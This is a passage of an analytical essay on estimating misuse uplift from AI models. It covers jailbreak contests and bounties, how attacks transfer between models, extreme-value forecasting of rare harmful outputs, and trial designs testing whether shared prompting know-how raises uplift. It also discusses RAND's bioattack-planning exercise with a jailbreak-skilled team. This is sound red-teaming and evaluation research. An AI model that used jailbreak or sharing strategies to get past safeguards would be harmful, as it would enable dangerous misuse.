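Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks that worked on one model would work on others, by running 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded against Opus. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same pattern in the earlier contest. The best attacks a community finds against a well-guarded model could therefore be useful against many others,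 while a large collection of jailbreaks for weak models might add little to the risk from strong ones.

In other ways, contests make the task easier than it is for people on a forum. Entrants in Anthropic's demo could learn from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone planning real harm could learn this only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged all week, so nobody had to start again after a repair. However, Gray Swan bans automated submissions, while real attackers can use any software they like.

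Contests also attract different people from bounties that require an application, which draw people with relevant experience. Any adult US resident could enter the online qualifier for a US government pilot exercise described in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), and 457 people enrolled. Neither method recruits many people who intend harm. That matters little for learning whether a jailbreak exists, but it matters more for estimating how many people will look for one.

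The size of an unclaimed reward is a poor measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find. OpenAI raised its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 in 2026. Suppose a skilled person would need 200 hours to find one and values their time at $100 an hour, for a total cost of $20,000. If only the first finder is paid and this person has a one in four chance of being first, their expected payment is $12,500, which is too little to justify the work. The $50,000 reward could therefore go unclaimed even though the jailbreak would cost less than half that amount to find.

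Organisers can release what they collected after a contest ends so that later researchers can build on it. Palisade ran a bounty for examples of AI agents misbehaving, paid for nine of the 295 submissions and published the dataset (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025, *Misalignment Bounty*). Dziemian and colleagues were more cautious. They gave the full records to government institutes in Britain and the United States, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models. They published only 95 attacks, which worked against an open-weight model but no closed one.

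### Forecasting from a small sample

A contest can't include as many attempts as a model will face after release. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is meant to account for the attempts a contest leaves out. It uses a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query gets a harmful answer on a single try. Testers can use this probability to rank queries by how close they come to working, even when none has worked yet.

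"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" mainly forecasts the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which is roughly the strength of the best jailbreak in a sample of that size. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behavior. The paper also forecasts the share of queries whose elicitation probability will exceed a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one query will succeed if users send each one once.

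To make the highest probabilities easier to extrapolate, they convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, but it spreads out very small probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, then suggests what the top scores should look like. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three known shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution. Its upper tail shrinks exponentially, so if S is the share of queries with a score above ψ,

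ln S ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. This is a straight line, and they fit it to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that about one query in n should exceed:

ψ(n) ≈ −(ln n + b)/a

In terms of probabilities, this means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the number of zeros by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a success probability of at least one in a million (six zeros), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (four zeros). The number of zeros has fallen by a third, and the forecast is that it will keep falling by a third:

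| Number of queries | Success probability of the best query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answer, but someone who found the most effective of 100,000 queries could expect it to produce one within about 60 tries.

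### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological subjects. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake for a developer, and their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

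The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was still a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Using 1,000 queries in the test reduced it to a factor of about 20. With only ten scores to fit a line to, a different sample can give a noticeably different line.

Most of these tests measured how likely the model was to produce one particular sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating thousands of answers. But a real user would accept any wording that conveyed the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled up to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the best query would work more than half the time. A key term is weak evidence that an answer is useful, so the method is better at forecasting whether safeguards will fail than whether anyone could act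 on the answer.

### Searchers who learn

It would be reasonable to assume that later queries will resemble the test queries if 100,000 people each wrote one without seeing anyone else's. But when a forum member posts a query that works once in 60 tries, others will write variations on it instead of starting again. If one in 100 of those variations works half the time, a few hundred more attempts will probably produce a query that works about 30 times as often as the forecast for the best of 100,000. The straight line fitted to the original queries does not predict this increase.

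Something similar may have happened within individual contestants' work in the hidden-instructions contest. For three of the models, successes began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be when people found effective strategies and began to reuse them. A forecast based on the first few thousand attempts would not have predicted the faster rise.

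Learning can also make the forecast too high. If most members keep copying a jailbreak that the developer has already fixed, 100,000 queries may contain only a few hundred different ideas, and the best of them will be weaker than forecast.

Jones and colleagues suggest using the method on live traffic, so a developer can update the forecast as people's queries change. This would help if a community improves its techniques over several weeks, but much less if one post makes a jailbreak available to everyone overnight.

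Researchers could use contest records to measure how much adaptation matters. They could run each query from the first few days many times against the same version of the model, forecast the strongest query of the final days, and compare that forecast with the queries entrants later wrote. In a contest that bans sharing, the forecast error would show the effect of individuals learning from their own attempts. If the error were larger for people who could read one another's posts, the difference would give a first estimate of what sharing adds.

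## Trials in which participants may share what they learn

Contests and forecasts leave out people who work without a model, so measuring how much sharing adds to uplift requires a trial. At least one published trial has used small teams, but none seems to have varied whether participants could exchange advice. Designs that would do this are still only proposals, although researchers in other fields already use most of the methods.

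### Four groups instead of two

Varying both access to a model and permission to share makes four groups. Suppose that 5% of people working alone succeed without a model and 8% succeed with one. Two invented cases show how differently sharing could turn out:

| | Succeed without a model | Succeed with a model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| Sharing, case A | 12% | 24% | 12 points |
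| Sharing, case B | 20% | 22% | 2 points |

Let M be the success rate with a model and N the rate without one. The amount that sharing adds to uplift is

(M − N when sharing) − (M − N when alone)

In case A, the uplift is 12 points when participants can share what they learn and 3 when they are isolated, so a trial of isolated people would miss 9 points, or three-quarters of the uplift. Members might be teaching one another how to use the model as well as how to do the task. In case B, the uplift is 2 points with sharing and 3 without, a difference of −1 point, perhaps because advice about the task itself gives participants most of the help the model would have given.

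Leaving out the people without a model would save money, but the experimenter could then hardly tell the cases apart, because success would rise from 8% to 24% in case A and from 8% to 22% in case B.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose comparing people without AI, AI alone, and people with AI, where the "people" can be individuals or teams. A trial that used only teams would measure the uplift for people who share, but would not show how it differs from the uplift for people who work alone. Their list of other conditions to vary includes training, software tools and repeated use, but not contact between participants.

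The AI-alone condition would still be worth adding to a computer-based trial. Suppose a group succeeds 24% of the time. If the model alone succeeds 30% of the time, the group has mostly learned to interfere less with the model, but if the model alone succeeds only 10% of the time, the group has found a better way of working with it.

The groups should differ only in what the experimenter means to vary. Writing a post can help people think, so isolated participants should have a private notebook that looks like the sharing group's message board. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly recommends giving participants without AI the same interface with the AI features switched off. In a laboratory, people can also affect one another without exchanging advice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that when participants share equipment, one person's mistake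 can spoil another's work. If only the sharing groups used common equipment, researchers could not separate the effects of such mistakes from the effects of bad advice.

Paying participants with individual prizes would discourage sharing, as it does in contests, and might tempt isolated participants to break the rules. A flat wage avoids both problems, though it may make people try less hard.

### Why ordinary trials assume that nobody shares

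Ordinary trials assume that one participant's result does not depend on what the experimenter gives anyone else, which is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption. Under that assumption, each person has two possible results, one with the model and one without, and the trial estimates the average difference between them.

If ten people can talk to one another, a person's result may depend on which of the ten have the model. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to assign the model, so each person could have 1,024 possible results instead of one with the model and one without, and the effect of the model would no longer be a single number.

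*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of an employee who passes AI-generated templates to colleagues who have no AI. The colleagues do better, so the AI appears to help less than it does. The usual remedy is to randomize teams instead of individuals. Paskov and colleagues consider this kind of interference a familiar problem, but one whose standard remedies are inadequate in trials of language models. Randomizing teams also only contains the spillover, whereas a trial of sharing needs to measure it.

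### Direct, spillover and total effects

Hudgens and Halloran (2008) developed a way to measure spillover by randomising in two stages. According to *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013), the experimenter first randomly chooses which groups will receive a treatment, then randomly chooses which members of those groups will get it. The method assumes that effects can spread within a group but not between groups.

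In a trial of prompting know-how, everyone could have the same model, and the treatment could be a lesson in a useful technique. The experimenter would teach it to half the members of some groups and to nobody in the others. Let t be the success rate of the people who had the lesson, u the rate of their untaught groupmates, and c the rate in groups where nobody had it. Then:

- The direct effect is t − u, the benefit of having the lesson for someone in a group where others have had it.
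- The spillover effect is u − c, the benefit to an untaught person of having groupmates who had the lesson.
- The total effect is t − c, the benefit of having the lesson in such a group compared with being in a group where nobody had it.

The total is the sum of the other two, because u cancels out:

(t − u) + (u − c) = t − c

For example, if t is 20%, u is 14% and c is 8%, the direct and spillover effects are 6 points each and the total is 12. An experimenter who compared only people in the same group would report 6 points. If every untaught member copied the technique perfectly, that comparison would show no effect, however much the technique helped.

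Hudgens and Halloran also define an overall effect, which compares the average results of whole groups. With half of each group taught, the average in this example is 17%, which is 9 points higher than in groups where nobody had the lesson. This figure is more useful for estimating misuse because it includes everybody.

Teaching the technique also helps because small groups are unlikely to discover a rare one themselves. If one person in 2,000 would find a technique alone, a group of ten has a 0.5% chance of including someone who would find it. A trial that waited for groups to discover such a technique would mostly measure how well people pool ordinary experience. If the experimenter teaches it, the trial can measure how far a rare technique spreads. Teaching one member in some groups and five in others would show how many people need to know a technique before most of the group uses it.

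Real forums, however, do not divide into sealed groups. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* extends the approach to social networks, where one person may influence several overlapping groups. To use it, the experimenter would need to know who could read whose posts, which is easy to record on a message board built for the trial.

### The cost in precision

People who share advice tend to succeed or fail together, so ten of them provide less information than ten people working separately. The within-group correlation, ρ, measures how alike their results are. It is 0 if groupmates' results are no more alike than strangers' and 1 if they are identical.

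To see the cost, add up the results of m people. If they are independent, the variance of the total is m times the variance of one person's result. If they share, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a further ρ times that variance. Dividing the second total by the first gives the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. A trial with 153 people, the size of Active Site's laboratory trial, would be as informative as one with about 55 independent participants. Matching 153 independent participants would take about 430 people.

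Adding groups helps much more than enlarging them. At the same correlation, 15 groups of ten provide about as much information as 54 independent people. Tripling the size of each group raises that number only to 66, and it can't exceed 75 however large the groups are.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that a pilot would have to check. It could easily be higher if good techniques spread through entire groups. At 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the effect of sharing may be hardest to measure when sharing works best.

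An experimenter who treated participants as independent would be far too confident in the results. With a design effect of 2.8, the true standard error is about 1.7 times the reported one, so a difference that seemed to have a 5% probability of arising by chance would have a probability of about 24%.

The formula does not apply to every comparison in a two-stage trial. The direct effect compares people in the same group, so influences on the whole group largely cancel out. Those influences fully affect estimates of the spillover effect, which compares different groups. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2023) provides tools for planning trials that estimate both effects.

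The four-group design needs even more participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing whether one factor changes the effect of another takes about four times as many people as testing a single effect of the same size. The experimenter has to divide participants among four groups instead of two, then combine the uncertainty from all four.

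In case A, a trial would require about 400 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the 9-point difference between the two uplifts, if everyone's results were independent. With a design effect of 2.8 in the two sharing groups, it would require about 900 in each group, or 3,600 in all. Detecting the one-point fall in case B would require tens of thousands in each group.

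A laboratory trial with 3,600 participants is not realistic. Righetti, writing for METR, put the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and said it took four people more than a year. He considers a shortage of capable staff a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the costs were fixed, so doubling the number of participants would not double the cost, but finding 3,600 people and enough laboratory benches would still be difficult.

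Experimenters could learn more from each participant by scoring progress as well as final success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends dividing a procedure into parts that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one, and recording the number and kinds of mistakes. It also argues that uplift studies should aim for rich description instead of formal statistical tests. Description would be especially useful in a trial of sharing, since the messages would show which tips spread and who tried them, but description alone could not show whether those people would have succeeded without the tips.

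Opening the message boards in stages is another way to reduce the number of participants needed. Paskov and colleagues list phased rollouts among the solutions experts suggested for uplift studies in general. Members of every group would first work separately, and the experimenter would open each group's board in a randomly chosen week. Comparing each group with its own earlier results would remove much of the effect of lasting differences between groups. The order cannot be reversed, though, because people would still remember what they had read after the board closed.

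### Giving people a fixed pack of advice

A much cheaper design keeps participants apart but gives some of them a pack of advice collected from a community. All the results stay independent, so the trial doesn't need extra participants to offset a design effect.

Two earlier trials came close to this. Active Site trained all its participants in using models. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which every team received a two-page introduction to AI assistants, including guidance on prompting and jailbreaking. Because everyone received this training or guidance, neither trial could measure how much it helped. Giving it to a randomly chosen half would have allowed that measurement at little extra cost, though the result would have been imprecise with so few successes or teams.

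If the pack contains only prompting advice, the trial needs three groups: people without a model, people with one, and people with a model and the pack. If it also contains tips about the task, such as which materials to order, a fourth group should get those tips without a model. Otherwise the experimenter might credit prompting know-how with an improvement that came from the task tips.

A pack leaves out much of what a community does. Participants who follow its advice and are still stuck have nobody to ask. Nobody updates the pack when a new model comes out, corrects tips that prove wrong, or adds new discoveries. Suppose success with a model rises from 8% to 14% with a pack and to 24% in a group that can talk. The pack's gain is then 6 percentage points, compared with the group's 16.

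A pack compiled by an expert could also make sharing look more useful than it is, because the expert will remove plainly wrong advice that forum readers have to sort out for themselves. The experimenter could test this by giving some participants the expert's selection and others a random sample of posts. The difference between their results would show how much the expert's sorting helped.

If everyone receives the same pack, a trial with thousands of people could measure that pack's effect precisely and still provide little evidence about community advice in general. Using packs from ten communities would be better, but people with the same pack would then tend to succeed or fail together, so the design effect would apply again.

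Participants could write the pack themselves. One set of people would work alone and write down what they had learned, the next set would start with those notes and revise them, and so on. If success kept rising from one set to the next while the model stayed the same, the advice would be getting better. The trial would need several separate chains of sets, because one lucky author could account for the rise in a single chain.

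A trial that gives participants a pack of written advice is the sensible place to start, because it is inexpensive and a large effect would show that isolated novices do not represent people who can read good advice. Finding no effect would be much less informative, because people might still learn a great deal from being able to ask questions.

### RAND's exercise with small teams

The RAND exercise is the closest published precedent for a trial with groups. Fifteen teams of three played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. They had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. All teams could use the internet, and RAND randomly chose some to also use a 2023 model. Experts then scored the plans' feasibility from 1 to 9.

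Among the 12 main teams, those with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the 15 plans was workable. But with only four teams in the internet-only group, the exercise could also have missed a real improvement of half a point.

Team members could teach one another freely. RAND suggested that each main team include a strategist and people with experience in language models and in biology. Such a team resembles a small group of accomplices more than a forum. The exercise cannot show what sharing added, because RAND did not compare the teams with individuals working alone, and the teams did not work together as a larger community.

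One result looks like evidence that prompting know-how matters. When the main teams struggled to get useful help from the models, RAND added a team whose members were skilled at jailbreaking but had no experience in biology or operations. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of the 15, while the plan from the main team with the same model and scenario scored 3.24.

However, Mouton and colleagues give good reasons not to credit the jailbreaks. Four experts scored this plan instead of eight, and it did not go through the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat logs and interviews, the team did well in biology mainly by reading published research carefully, and it did not rely on the model for its central tactics. Two other teams with a model but little knowledge of biology or AI came last and third from last.

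Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. Future trials would therefore need many teams, or teams with more similar skills. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the sample as 15 teams, not 45 people, in its comparison of uplift studies. This is the right count because each team produced a single plan.

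Trials with teams of experts would be even harder. Righetti expects that experts would be hard to recruit, and that success would be hard to define when the task is new research with no established procedure. He recommends starting to pilot such trials now.

### Keeping the trial from adding to the problem

A trial in which participants share what they learn could itself produce a collection of tested techniques and a group of people who know how to use them. Trials that keep participants apart carry less of this risk because no participant learns what the others found.

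Harmless stand-in tasks remove the most immediate danger. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, participants tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. The study's rules for choosing a task exclude hazardous materials and anything that could become hazardous through a likely mistake, and require observers to watch participants at all times. Trials in which participants share what they learn need an even wider margin of safety, because one person's bad idea can quickly spread to the rest of the group.

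Prompting know-how developed on a harmless task may also work on a harmful one. If participants find a jailbreak, the researchers can report it to the developer and wait for a fix before publishing. They can't do this with a better way of getting laboratory advice, because the developer has no reason to block it.

The groups should therefore be closed. The researchers would vet the members, run the message board themselves, and require participants to keep what they learned confidential, as OpenAI does in its biological bounties. They should also agree beforehand on which discoveries would make them pause the trial and whom they would tell. Participants will still remember the techniques they learn, which is a reason to avoid the most dangerous subjects, even in stand-in form.

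Closed groups are less realistic. They could make sharing look more helpful than it is, because ten vetted people who know that someone is reading their messages will probably give one another more honest advice than strangers on a crime forum would, and will meet no scammers. They could also make it look less helpful than it is, because ten people will make fewer discoveries than the many members of a large forum.

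Participants have to agree to have their messages recorded. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also suggests giving the comparison group access to AI after a study, out of fairness. In a trial of sharing, the equivalent would be to give isolated participants everything the groups had learned, which would spread the techniques further. Extra pay would be a safer way to treat them fairly.

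Existing trials offer a model for outside review. An ethics board approved Hong and colleagues' protocol, and an advisory board that included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes review sensitive studies before they begin and keep the plans in repositories with restricted access. The same repositories could hold the messages from a trial of sharing. Researchers could publish the success rates of all four groups without the advice, and approved reviewers could check the messages to see whether prompting know-how had caused the difference.
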